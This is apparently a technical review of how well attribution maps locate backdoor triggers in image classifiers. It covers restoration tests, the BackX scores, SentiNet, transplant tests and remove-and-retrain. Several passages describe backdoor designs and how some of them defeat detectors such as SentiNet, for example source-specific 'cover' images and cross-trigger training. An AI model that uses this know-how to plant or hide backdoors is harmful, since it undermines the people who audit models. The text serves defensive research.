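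They tested nine attribution methods on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. Grad-CAM and FullGrad produce coarse maps from the network's internal grid, and FullGrad also includes gradients of the network's bias terms. Plain gradients, guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are based on gradients at the image itself, which SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies. Integrated gradients, a version of it with uniform-noise references, and two newer methods called AGI and LPI add up gradients along a path from a reference image. These four differ in the path and the reference. The triggers were blended watermarks and the invisible noise from Li and colleagues' sample-specific attack.

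Yang and colleagues left out LIME, occlusion and SHAP, which they consider unreliable and slow, and LRP and DeepLIFT, for violating basic axioms such as completeness. Their results are hard to compare with Lin and colleagues' because the two studies share only plain gradients, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM. Yang and colleagues' stricter test therefore doesn't cover LIME, which had the highest recovering rates on small triggers.

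Two of BackX's three kinds of score are the attack success rate on restored images, which should be low, and trigger recall, the fraction of the trigger that is restored. Restoring a random fraction $k$ of the image's pixels gives an expected recall of $k$, so a recall of 0.10 is no better than chance if a tenth of the image was restored. If the trigger mask covers every pixel, recall is exactly $k$ for every attribution map and cannot be used to rank them. When Yang and colleagues compared ways of processing the maps, they set $k$ to the trigger's share of the image, which makes recall equal to precision.

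The third kind of score uses the model's logits, which are its raw scores for each class before it converts them into probabilities. Let $f_t$ be the logit for the target class and $f_y$ the logit for the true class. Yang and colleagues define two fractional changes:

$$\Delta f_t = \frac{f_t(\hat{x}) - f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde{x}) - f_t(x)}, \qquad \Delta f_y = \frac{f_y(\hat{x}) - f_y(\tilde{x})}{f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde{x})}$$

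$\Delta f_t$ is the fraction of the trigger's boost to the target class that remains after restoration. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the target logit returns to its clean level, so $1-\Delta f_t$ measures suppression. $\Delta f_y$ measures recovery, the fraction of the true class's lost score that is regained. It starts at 0 and reaches 1 on the clean image.

The subtractions matter because the ship in a photograph is still visible after the trigger is stamped on it. Suppose the ship logit is 10 on the clean image and 4 on the triggered one. Dividing the logit by its clean value would give a map a recovery score of 40% before any pixels are restored. With the subtractions, the score starts at zero.

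Yang and colleagues ask for both suppression and recovery because a map can achieve the first without the second. Their concern is attribution methods that derive from adversarial attacks. Such a method may find pixels whose alteration lowers the target score without finding the ones that made the model abandon the true class. In the 2024 version of the benchmark, they combine the two measurements into a fractional logit change:

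$$\text{FLC} = \mathbb{E}\Big[(\Delta f_y)^2 + (1-\Delta f_t)^2\Big]$$

The average is over test images that do not belong to the target class. Full restoration gives 2 and no restoration gives 0. But adding the squares does not actually require both conditions to hold, as an example with invented logits shows:

| Image | Aeroplane logit | Ship logit | Suppression | Recovery | FLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
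| Triggered | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Restored with map 1 | 5 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Restored with map 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Restored with map 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 |

Map 1 achieves 70% of each goal and makes "ship" score higher than "aeroplane" again. Map 2 removes the aeroplane evidence but restores none of the ship evidence. Yang and colleagues want to catch this failure, yet Map 2 scores slightly higher than Map 1. Map 3 pushes the ship logit below its triggered level and scores highest, because squaring makes its negative recovery count as positive. Clean pixels may rarely have that effect, but it would raise the score when they did. Reporting suppression and recovery separately, or using the smaller of the two as the combined score, would avoid this.

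The recovery term can also be unstable. A backdoor can succeed by raising the target logit a lot while barely lowering the true one. Then $f_y(x)$ and $f_y(\tilde{x})$ are nearly equal, the denominator of $\Delta f_y$ is close to zero, and a small change in the numerator can produce a very large score. Yang and colleagues also define these measurements for probabilities, which the trigger usually shifts much more because raising one class's probability must lower others.

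### What the maps recovered

Yang and colleagues found that the attribution methods were better at suppressing the target class than at restoring the true one. This is a reason to be cautious about necessity tests that only check whether the planted output stops. A backdoor may need most of its trigger, so removing a modest part could break it while the rest still covers or distorts some of the object. The model then no longer classifies the image as an aeroplane, but doesn't readily recognise it as a ship either.

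With blended triggers, though, recovery also depends on how much the restored pixels reveal about the object. Restoring a pixel over the ship removes some of the watermark and also gives the model a clearer view of the ship. A map that merely outlined the ship could therefore raise the true class's score even if the model detected the watermark mainly from the sky. This is less of a problem for a small patch in the corner, since the pixels underneath it seldom help identify the object. For a large blended trigger, a fair comparison would include a map made for the true class on the clean image. If restoring the pixels that this map highlights recovers just as much, the recovery score is little evidence that the map being tested located the trigger.

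More visible triggers were not easier to locate. A person would find a watermark at half strength much more easily than one at a tenth, but attribution maps depend on how the model computes its output. A strong trigger might give the model a clear enough signal from only a few pixels. An accurate map would then highlight only those pixels and have low trigger recall. A strong trigger might also push the target score into the flat region where gradients vanish. Measuring how much of the trigger the model needs at each strength would help separate these explanations.

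Absolute values did better than signed ones for all three gradient-based methods on all three datasets. For the methods that add up gradients along a path, the advantage was smaller on datasets with darker images. FullGrad's results varied across datasets. Someone who runs a restoration test on only one version of a map should therefore try the other before concluding that the method failed.

### Whether restored images stay in distribution

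The main technical argument for restoration is that it avoids unfamiliar inputs. Lin and colleagues claim in their 2020 preprint that it "circumvents the distribution shift problem", because the clean image and the triggered image both come from the distribution the model was trained on. Both images do come from that distribution, but the model is tested on $\hat{x}$, which is usually a mixture of them.

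Yang and colleagues give a more careful argument, which they state as a proposition. In it, $\Omega$ is some measure of the distance between two images. The premises are:

1. A clean model gives $x$ and every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ the same, correct label.
2. The triggered image lies within a distance $\tilde{\epsilon}$ of the clean one, and the backdoor makes the model misclassify it anyway.
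3. Restoration moves the image towards its clean state, so $\Omega(x,\hat{x}) \le \Omega(x,\tilde{x})$.
4. Backdoor triggers are stealthy, so $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is very small, and in particular $\tilde{\epsilon} \le \epsilon$.

The restored image is therefore within $\epsilon$ of the clean one. Yang and colleagues conclude that it remains in the original training distribution.

The third premise holds for the usual distances, which add up the pixel differences or take the largest. Each pixel of the restored image is either clean or exactly as the attacker left it, so no pixel is further from its clean value than before. The premise could fail for a distance that is sensitive to edges, since restoring half of a smooth watermark creates a sharp border that neither the clean image nor the attacked one had.

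The fourth premise is plausible for invisible noise, but much less plausible for a watermark at half strength, which can change every pixel it covers by up to half the brightness range. A white square changes few pixels, but it can change each of them from black to white. The right-hand side of the inequality is also a problem, because ordinary classifiers are not robust to all small changes. One of the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in clean models was no larger, as a share of the image, than the white square. If distance is measured by the number of altered pixels, $\epsilon$ for such a model would be smaller than the white square.

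Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that a clean model would still label the restored image correctly, which doesn't mean that the image resembles the training data. A model could correctly label a photograph of a ship with a strange speckle pattern even if no training photograph had such a pattern. And the test runs on the backdoored model, whose training data contained clean images and fully triggered ones.

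In the running example, if an attribution map covers five of the white square's nine pixels, the restored image is a ship with four white pixels in the corner. This image is closer to the clean photograph than the triggered image was, but the model never trained on images with only four of those pixels stamped in. It was trained to answer "ship" with no stamped pixels and "aeroplane" with all nine, which doesn't determine its answer for four.

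If the model still answers "aeroplane", the five restored pixels were not necessary in that photograph, since the other four were enough. This result is correct even though the input is unusual, because testing necessity means seeing what the model does without those five pixels. A grey fill would make the input more unusual by adding a new object. If the model answers "ship", the restored pixels were necessary. If it answers "bird", the planted output has stopped, but the four remaining pixels may have confused the model in some other way, which a label-only necessity test would miss. Checking that the true class returns helps the tester avoid counting that disruption as a clean success.

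With a blended watermark, restoring the top-ranked half of the pixels may leave a scatter of clean and altered pixels, with abrupt jumps between neighbours. When the trigger is invisible noise, the jumps are too faint to see, but a network trained to detect that noise may still respond to them. A tester could measure how unfamiliar these mixed images are to the model by restoring random regions of the same size and counting how often the model gives a label that is neither the true class nor the target.

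Yang and colleagues concede that their benchmark "cannot perfectly eliminate" the shift, and describe what remains as subtle and bounded by $\epsilon$. They point out that trigger recall avoids the problem because it compares two masks and never runs the model on an altered image. However, recall does not measure how much each pixel affects the output. It also treats the planted trigger as the correct answer, so it can have the problem with trigger generalization that Ya and colleagues raised against overlap scores. A restoration test is less exposed to that objection because it measures the effect of pixels in the image, whatever else might have activated the backdoor.

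A second proposition concerns the mask. If the mask's shape $S$ carries almost no information about a class $c$, then

$$I(c;\hat{x}) \approx I(c;\hat{x}\mid S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the shape of the mask contributes almost nothing to what the restored image reveals about the class. Yang and colleagues argue that restoration meets the condition for the target class, because the inserted pixels come from a clean image of something else, and that it therefore largely avoids class information leakage. The algebra at the start of this section supports them for regions outside the trigger, where the mask leaves no trace at all. Inside the trigger, the boundary between restored and altered pixels can still show some of the mask's shape.

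### When nobody has the clean image

These measures all require the clean counterpart of the triggered image. An auditor who has only a photograph with an odd white square cannot compute the recovering rate or the fractional logit change. Trigger recall also requires knowing where the trigger is.

The auditor can sometimes obtain something close to a clean counterpart. Gu and colleagues' trigger was a physical Post-it note, so someone could photograph the sign with the note and again from the same place without it. A fixed camera may have recorded the scene just before the trigger appeared, and the owner of an edited photograph may still have the original file. The auditor should first run the model on the candidate clean image. If it already gives the planted output, the image may contain another trigger, or the backdoor may have nothing to do with the output. If the light or framing differs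 between the two photographs, restoring a region changes more than the trigger, so restoring the wrong region may also affect the output.

Without the clean pixels, the auditor has to guess what the trigger region originally contained. Benchmark results can help the auditor choose an attribution method, but a high average recovering rate on known backdoors does not verify the region highlighted in one suspicious photograph. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 gave opposite results for the same method at almost the same IoU, so a good benchmark score may not hold after even a small change in the setting.

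The recovering rate and the BackX scores also measure only necessity. In the two-square photograph, $A$ would therefore get a perfect recovering rate under the AND rule and zero under the OR rule.

A researcher with both versions of the image can check sufficiency with very little extra work by swapping $S$ and $1-S$ in the restoration formula. This restores everything *except* the attributed region, which is equivalent to copying that region into the clean image. Square $A$ would then correctly fail under the AND rule and pass under the OR rule. A map that highlights the whole image would still pass, so the region's size needs the same control as before. The test also keeps the region in its original position in the same photograph, so a pass doesn't show whether those pixels would work in a different position or photograph.

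## Moving the region into other images

A transplant test pastes the attributed region into many other clean images to see whether it works without the rest of the original photograph. Suppose a tester copies the white square from the photograph of a ship into 100 pictures of dogs, lorries and frogs, and the model labels 93 of them as aeroplanes. This is the most direct test of sufficiency because the square is all that these pictures share with the original, so nothing else from that scene can produce the effect.

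Known triggers can have high success rates on this test. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) put each of 200 triggers into 100 photographs and fed the resulting images to a backdoored vision-language model, which answers in text. On average, the triggers produced their planted outputs 95% of the time as patches and 86% of the time as faint noise.

### SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built an early attack detector around the transplant test. It is meant to catch any small pattern that takes over a model's output on many different images. For an incoming image that the model assigns to class $y$, SentiNet goes through these steps:

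1. Cut the image into segments, run the model on each one, and keep the two most confident classes other than $y$. For the stamped photograph, "ship" would probably be one of them.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM map for $y$ and keep every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum.
3. Make the same kind of mask for each of the two other classes and subtract it from the mask for $y$. The original mask and the two reduced ones are the candidate regions.
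4. Overlay each candidate region on held-out clean images (100 in the experiments) and count how many the model now assigns to $y$.
5. Fill the same area of those images with an inert pattern, usually random noise, and record the model's average confidence.
6. Compare both numbers with results from clean inputs. A curve fitted to the clean results marks the normal range, and SentiNet flags images that lie too far above it.

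The subtraction matters because Grad-CAM often highlights more than the trigger. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, the mask for a face-recognition model covered both the trigger and the person's face, and subtracting the other classes' masks left a much more precise region.

Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet detected 96.22% of successful attacks and correctly passed 95.36% of clean images, both unweighted averages over five experiments. Two experiments used different inert patterns on the same face-recognition model, which was backdoored by directly changing its weights. Another two used adversarial patches, which fool an untampered model. Only one used a backdoor from poisoned data, with a yellow flower on stop signs as the trigger, and its corresponding rates were 85.0% and 86.9%. Chou and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's maps were coarser for that model, so the masks included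 unrelated parts of the image.

These rates measure how well SentiNet detects attacks, not how faithful the attribution maps are. SentiNet can still detect an attack when the mask contains a lot of background along with the trigger. It may miss an attack because the map pointed to the wrong place or because the right region failed the transplant test. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) attributes SentiNet's failure on optimized triggers to Grad-CAM's inability to locate them accurately.

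The rates also depend heavily on the attack. SentiNet detected 98.5% of single adversarial patches in its original evaluation, with patches that each covered about a quarter of the image. When *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) tested SentiNet on another network with patches that covered 5–7% of the image, SentiNet detected only 73.04% of them and wrongly flagged 7.66% of clean images.

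### When the region only covers the object

A large region can change a model's predictions just by hiding what the host image showed. Suppose a tester has 100 clean host images, none of which the model labels as an aeroplane. The tester cuts a 20×20 piece of sea from the middle of the stamped photograph, well away from the trigger, and pastes it into every host. The piece covers 39% of each image, including most of the object. The tester then repeats this with noise in the same place. The table gives invented results for this region and three comparisons.

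| Pasted region | Label changes | Changes to "aeroplane" | Label changes with noise | Changes to "aeroplane" with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 3×3 | 94 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Sea, 20×20 | 82 | 3 | 80 | 3 |
| The same sea, in a model that labels unclear images "aeroplane" | 82 | 61 | 80 | 60 |
| Corner containing the white square, 20×20 | 90 | 85 | 60 | 2 |

If the tester counts every changed label, the sea scores 82 and looks almost as effective as the white square. Counting only changes to the target class reduces its score to 3. This restriction is not enough in the third row, where the model happens to assign the aeroplane label to anything it cannot recognise. The tester can detect this by comparing the sea with the noise, which produces almost as many aeroplane labels.

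The two controls combine into one score. For $n$ hosts $h_i$ and a noise fill $u$,

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[f(h_i[R\leftarrow\tilde{x}])=t\big]-\mathbf{1}\big[f(h_i[R\leftarrow u])=t\big]\Big)$$

The white square scores 0.93, the sea 0 and 0.01, and the corner 0.83. The corner's high score is correct because the corner contains the trigger, but the tester still has to report the corner's size.

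SentiNet counts only images assigned to $y$, but its inert-pattern control averages the model's confidence regardless of the class it chooses. Low confidence suggests that the region covers the object, but a model can also be confidently wrong about an image with a block of noise in it, so counting labels is safer. The confidence measure can also wrongly fail a large region that contains a trigger, because filling the region with noise lowers confidence and makes the region look harmless. Chou and colleagues found that partly transparent adversarial patches covering more than 35% of the image could escape detection while still fooling the model 90% of the time.

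SentiNet's count also includes test images that already belonged to $y$. This matters little with ImageNet's 1,000 classes but more with the ten in the running example.

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, separately measure the share of hosts that take on the suspicious image's label and the share that keep their own. The remaining hosts change to a third class. For the sea in the second row, the three shares are 3%, 18% and 79%, and the large remainder is a sign that the pasted region covered the hosts' own content. Fu and colleagues also paste regions from clean images into the suspicious one, which amounts to a necessity test with real image content as the fill.

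An attacker who knew which inert pattern a defender would use could train the model to give the planted output in response to it, making the real trigger seem no stronger than this control. Chou and colleagues point out that the defender can choose the pattern after the attacker has finished training, and can test whether it affects the model before using it.

Another way to avoid covering the object is to paste the region somewhere less important. Jujutsu places it over the part of the host image with the lowest attribution scores. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, this reduced false alarms from 2.9% with random placement to 1.55%, with little change in the detection rate. This placement suits adversarial patches, which attackers optimize to work anywhere in an image, but backdoor triggers often work only in certain positions.

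### Changes in position, size and brightness

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li and colleagues measured how moving a trigger after training affects the attack's success rate. Their trigger was a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. The success rate was 100% with the square in its usual position, but fell below 50% when the square was moved by two or three pixels.

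They also flipped each image, which moved the square to a different corner and reduced the success rate to 1.1% on one network and 0.8% on another. Shrinking the image slightly and padding it back to its original size reduced the rate to 1.6% and 1.5%. Darkening the grey pixels sharply weakened the backdoor, but brightening them had no effect.

Pasting this square into the middle of every host would probably produce a false fail. The first transplant should therefore keep the region's original coordinates, size and pixel values, as Fu and colleagues' method does. Matching the region's brightness to the host or smoothing its edges might make the result look more natural, but could also disable the trigger. Once the region has passed in its original position, moving it can show how well the backdoor generalizes to other positions.

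*A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023) found that attack success varied with trigger position. It concluded that convolutional networks sometimes use a feature's absolute location, even though they apply the same filters across the whole image. The attacker's training method also matters. Li and colleagues made backdoors much more robust by randomly transforming the stamped images during training.

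Reports that an attack works "at any position" are therefore ambiguous. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded with six trigger positions and four sizes. If experimenters train a new model for each position, such a result shows that an attacker can choose where to put the trigger. To predict how a transplant will behave, they have to train one model and then move the trigger.

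### Triggers that need another part of the image

A transplant can also fail because the attributed region leaves out part of the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a backdoor that requires both a hat and a bow tie, a case of the AND rule. If the map highlights only the hat, moving that region into other photographs will not activate the backdoor.

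In *Xplain*, Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier with a backdoor whose trigger consisted of two patches. One patch activated the backdoor on 2.42% of images and the other on 3.39%, but the two together activated it on 98.94%. A tester who finds separate hot spots should therefore transplant them together as well as individually, keeping the same distance between them.

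In another experiment, Kumari and colleagues trained a model on images with only a decoy patch, which kept their true labels, and on images with both the decoy and a real trigger, which got the planted label. The decoy alone activated the backdoor on 0.02% of images, while the real trigger had a success rate of 98.35%. Yet four existing attribution methods gave the decoy too much importance when both patches were present. Pasting the decoy by itself into clean images would expose that mistake, because it would rarely activate the backdoor.

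A trigger moved into another image can fail because the backdoor also depends on the class of the object in the image. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) planted backdoors that respond to the trigger only on images from one source class. Alongside the usual poisoned images, the training data included "cover" images from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. This trains the model to respond to the combination of trigger and source class. On GTSRB, with 2% poisoned images and 1% cover images, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class but only 4.7% of images from other classes.

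GTSRB has 43 classes. With hosts spread evenly over them, the exact trigger would pass on only about 7% of hosts, even though it almost never fails on the class the attacker cares about. Tang and colleagues showed that this defeats SentiNet even when it is given the exact trigger instead of a Grad-CAM map. At the threshold needed to detect 95% of triggered images, SentiNet wrongly flagged 82.6% of clean ones, compared with 0.08% for an ordinary backdoor.

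The remedy is to include many host images that resemble the suspicious one and to report results for each class separately. If the suspicious image shows a ship, the tester should try the region in other images of ships before declaring it harmless. A high success rate on ships and a low one elsewhere would also show the type of backdoor.

Blank or meaningless hosts, with no recognisable object, can have the opposite effect and make a trigger look much more reliable than it is on real photographs. Tang and colleagues trained an ordinary backdoor using 200 poisoned images from a single class and no cover images. The trigger worked on 54.6% of images across all classes, but on 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class.

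### Separating position from context

Kumari and colleagues argue that a trigger's links with other features are part of what causes a misclassification. In their example, a trigger in the top right corner of a picture of a tree makes the model label the picture "forest", but when the trigger is moved to the bottom right, the model labels it "tree" again. They explain that the move broke the links between the trigger and the tree's pixels.

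The example is only an illustration, with no measured success rate, and it has a simpler explanation. Moving the trigger changes both its distance from the tree and its position in the image. Li and colleagues found that changing a trigger's position can be enough to disable it, so the tree may be irrelevant.

Three transplants could help distinguish these explanations:

| Test | If only position matters | If the trigger needs the tree in the right relative position |
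|---|---|---|
| Trigger in its old position, in pictures without trees | Activates | Does not activate |
| Trigger in a new position, with the tree left in place | Does not activate | Does not activate |
| Trigger and tree moved together | Does not activate | Activates |

Kumari and colleagues' example corresponds to the middle row, where both explanations predict the same result. A backdoor might also depend on both position and context, and then none of the three tests would activate it. In that case, the tester could keep the trigger and the tree in their original places and change only the rest of the scene.

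Kumari and colleagues score the links between features by comparing how sensitive the attribution values are to different pixels. This score could suggest which parts of the scene to transplant along with the trigger. But it comes from the attributions themselves, so a high value doesn't show that removing the tree would disable the trigger. Their two-patch experiment and Tang and colleagues' work on source-specific backdoors are better evidence that context matters, because both groups measured attack success with and without the other part.

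### Triggers made for one image

Input-specific triggers can also cause false fails. Nguyen and Tran make their triggers non-reusable by adding a "cross-trigger" mode to training. They add the trigger generated for one image to a different, clean image and train the model to give the clean image's true label, which in effect trains it to make transplants fail.

A trigger generated for one image can still work in another, even when the attack gives each image a different trigger. Li and colleagues tested their sample-specific attack with triggers generated for other images. The success rate was 23.3% on ImageNet but 98.1% on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces. So a successful transplant does not show that the attacker used the same pattern everywhere. If a transplant fails and a clean version of the source image is available, copying the pattern into that version can test whether the pattern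 was sufficient in the source image.

### Backdoor triggers, adversarial patches and ordinary objects

Adversarial patches can pass a transplant test on normal models, so passing the test does not show that anyone planted a backdoor. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimized a patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations until it made classifiers output "toaster". When they placed a printed copy on a table next to a banana, a normal network's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

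Pasting an ordinary object into another image can also make the model predict that object's label. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, Jujutsu cut a Chihuahua out of one photograph and pasted it into a picture of a wading bird. The model answered "Chihuahua", and Jujutsu counted this as a sign of an attack, although the label reasonably described part of the new picture. Such false alarms occurred on about 4% of clean ImageNet images and 8–9% of images in a ten-class subset, but on none of the faces in CelebA. Chen and colleagues explain that a box around the most important pixels may contain a whole small animal, but usually contains only part of a face.

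To help separate these cases, the tester can train a clean model with the same architecture on trusted data, then repeat the transplant with the same region, hosts and positions. A backdoor trigger should have almost no effect on the clean model, because that model never learned to associate it with the target class. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) made this comparison for models that predict where people will look when searching a picture for something. The attack succeeded 55–64% of the time on backdoored models and 0.2% on a clean one.

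| Transplanted region | Suspicious model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger | Target label | Host's own label |
| Recognisable object from the target class | Target label | Target label |
| Adversarial patch that works across models | Target label | Target label |
| Adversarial patch made for the suspicious model only | Target label | Often the host's own label |

Many adversarial patches work across models. Brown and colleagues optimized one on four ImageNet classifiers and found that it also fooled a fifth. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides a dataset of patches made to transfer this way. The tester can distinguish such a patch from an ordinary object by comparing it with a photograph of the target class at the same size. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster as this control, and it was far less effective than their patch.

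An adversarial patch made for one model is harder to tell from a backdoor trigger because, like a trigger, it may fail on the clean model. Testing the patch on several clean models helps if it works on at least one of them. If the training data is available, the tester can also search it for the pattern. Finding the pattern on many images labelled with the target class would be strong evidence of poisoning.

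Other patterns may exploit the same backdoor as the planted trigger, so even a large difference between the models does not prove that the attacker planted the pattern being tested. *GARD* (2026) examined a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The planted trigger was a 16×16 patch in the bottom right corner. A 32×32 patch, optimized in the centre of the image without knowledge of the trigger, raised the average probability of the planted target more than that of any other ImageNet class.

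## Removing the region and retraining

Most of the tests described so far run a finished model on altered images, and the alterations themselves can confuse it. Remove-and-retrain deals with this by training a new model on images altered in the same way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the test to compare attribution methods. It goes as follows:

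1. Train a model, and use it to compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour, which is usually close to grey.
3. Train a new model with the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the edited training images.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the edited test images.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five models each time and averaging their accuracy.

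The faster accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

The argument for retraining is that a model treats grey pixels as uninformative only if it has learned to. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on intact images to 0.5% on the altered ones, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained enough information to classify well over half of them, so most of the original model's drop came from their unfamiliarity.

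Under this test, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, on three datasets and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge filter that uses no model. Averaging the squares of many noisy maps, or taking their variance, did far better than random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) traces the poor results to an unrealistic assumption in the test and gives the sign of the attributions as a concrete example. Signs do seem to matter, because squaring the scores before ranking the pixels lifted all three methods slightly above random in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

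### What the data still teach a new model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different model from the one that produced the maps. Yang and colleagues consider this a basic flaw because they think an evaluation should leave the explained model unchanged. Remove-and-retrain measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original model used.

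One of Hooker and colleagues' own demonstrations shows the difference. They generated data with 16 features and a label that depends only on whether a hidden number $z$ is positive:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features depend on $z$. The other terms are noise. Hooker and colleagues then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

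They take this as a success for retraining, and it is one if the aim is to find the features that carry information about the label. But the noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features, and least-squares models like theirs generally give some weight to the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise. Deleting those features without retraining damages the original model, which correctly shows that it depended on them. Retraining correctly shows that a new model can do without them, because it can cancel the noise with the four features that are left.

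A necessity claim about a backdoor concerns the original model, but retraining tests a new one, so a correct region can fail the test. Suppose the model in the running example uses only the right-hand column of the white square, and the attribution map highlights exactly those three pixels. The tester greys them out in every poisoned image and retrains. Each poisoned image still has six white pixels in the corner and the label "aeroplane", so the new model can learn a backdoor from those six. The attack success rate then stays high, and the correct region looks irrelevant. The same can happen with the two-square trigger under the AND rule. The original model needs both squares, but if the tester removes $A$ from all the training images, a new model can learn to respond to $B$ alone.

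Hooker and colleagues warn that when features are redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. They recommend measuring accuracy at many levels of removal and looking for a sudden fall. For a nine-pixel trigger, that fall may come only when the last pixel that distinguishes poisoned images from clean ones is removed. It would show that the removed pixels together contained everything a model could learn about the trigger from the data, but not which of them the original model used.

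Retraining tests also provide little information about individual images. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that these tests measure how informative a method's chosen features are on average.

### How a mask can reveal the label

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new model can learn from the mask itself. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. In their example, a classifier must predict whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map highlights the object, so the tester masks the left side of some images and the right side of others. A new model trained on the masked images can get every answer right from the position of the mask, so accuracy does not fall and the good map gets a bad score.

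Rong and colleagues measure the leak with mutual information. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the edited image. The information that $x'$ and $M$ together give about $C$ can be added up in either order:

$$I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M)$$

Moving one term across gives their identity:

$$\underbrace{I(C;x')}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

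The outcome is all the information the edited image contains about the label, and it limits how accurate the new model can be. Feature information is what the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what the test is meant to measure. Mask information is what the mask alone provides about the label. The mitigator is what the mask would add once the edited image is known.

If the fill is a flat grey that occurs nowhere else, the edited image reveals the mask. Seeing the mask separately adds no information, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information counts towards the outcome. The mitigator is larger when the fill blends in so well that the mask is hard to recover, and it then cancels most of the mask information.

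The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks from CIFAR-10 images. With masks from a noise-averaged version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a model trained on the full images. A second network, trained to identify which pixels had been replaced by the average colour, made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

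### A grey corner as a new trigger

Backdoors are especially prone to this kind of leak because the trigger is closely tied to one label. Nobody seems to have published a remove-and-retrain experiment on a backdoored model, so the following example is hypothetical, with invented numbers.

In the running example, the attacker has stamped the white square on 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, 250 from each of the ten classes, and labelled them all "aeroplane". The attribution method is perfect, so its top nine pixels in each poisoned image are exactly the square. In the 47,500 clean images, the top nine pixels usually lie on the object, and they cover the lower right corner in only about 48 images (0.1%). The tester replaces the top nine pixels in every image with grey.

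No white square remains, but about 2,548 images now have a grey square in the lower right corner. These include all 2,500 poisoned images, which are labelled "aeroplane", and about five clean images of aeroplanes, so about 98% of the images with a grey corner have that label. A new model can learn this rule as easily as the original model learned the white square. The mutual information between the white square and the "aeroplane" label was 0.152 bits. For the grey corner it is 0.146 bits, so the edit preserved 96% of the information it was meant to remove.

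The tester then greys out the trigger in stamped test images and runs the new model on them. The model still classifies nearly all of them as "aeroplane", so the test wrongly fails the correct region. A useless map that always highlights the top left corner would produce the same high attack success rate, because greying out that corner leaves every white square in place.

Testing the new model on *unedited* triggered images can give the opposite result. These images have a white square in the corner, which was absent from the new model's training images. If the model distinguishes white from grey, it labels a stamped ship as a ship, the attack success rate drops sharply, and the correct map passes. But in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, brightening a trigger's grey pixels did not weaken the backdoor, so a model that learned to respond to a grey corner might also respond to a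 white one. The correct map would then fail both versions of the test.

| Edit to the training images | Clue left in the poisoned images | Attack success, edited test images | Attack success, unedited triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map, grey fill | Grey corner | High | Low if the model distinguishes white from grey |
| Map that misses the trigger | White square | High | High |
| Lower right corner greyed in every image | None | Low | Low |

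The last row shows a simple remedy for triggers that always appear in the same place. If every image has a grey corner, the corner doesn't help predict the label. The share of grey-cornered images labelled "aeroplane" falls from 98% to 14.5%, which is the share in the whole training set. The 2,500 poisoned images become ordinary pictures, most with wrong labels. Ships with the correct label outnumber those labelled "aeroplane" by 19 to 1, so the new model should label ships correctly. Greying the wrong corner in every image would leave the white squares in place and the backdoor intact. Because the mask no longer depends on the image, this comparison works, but it tests one fixed region and not the individual maps.

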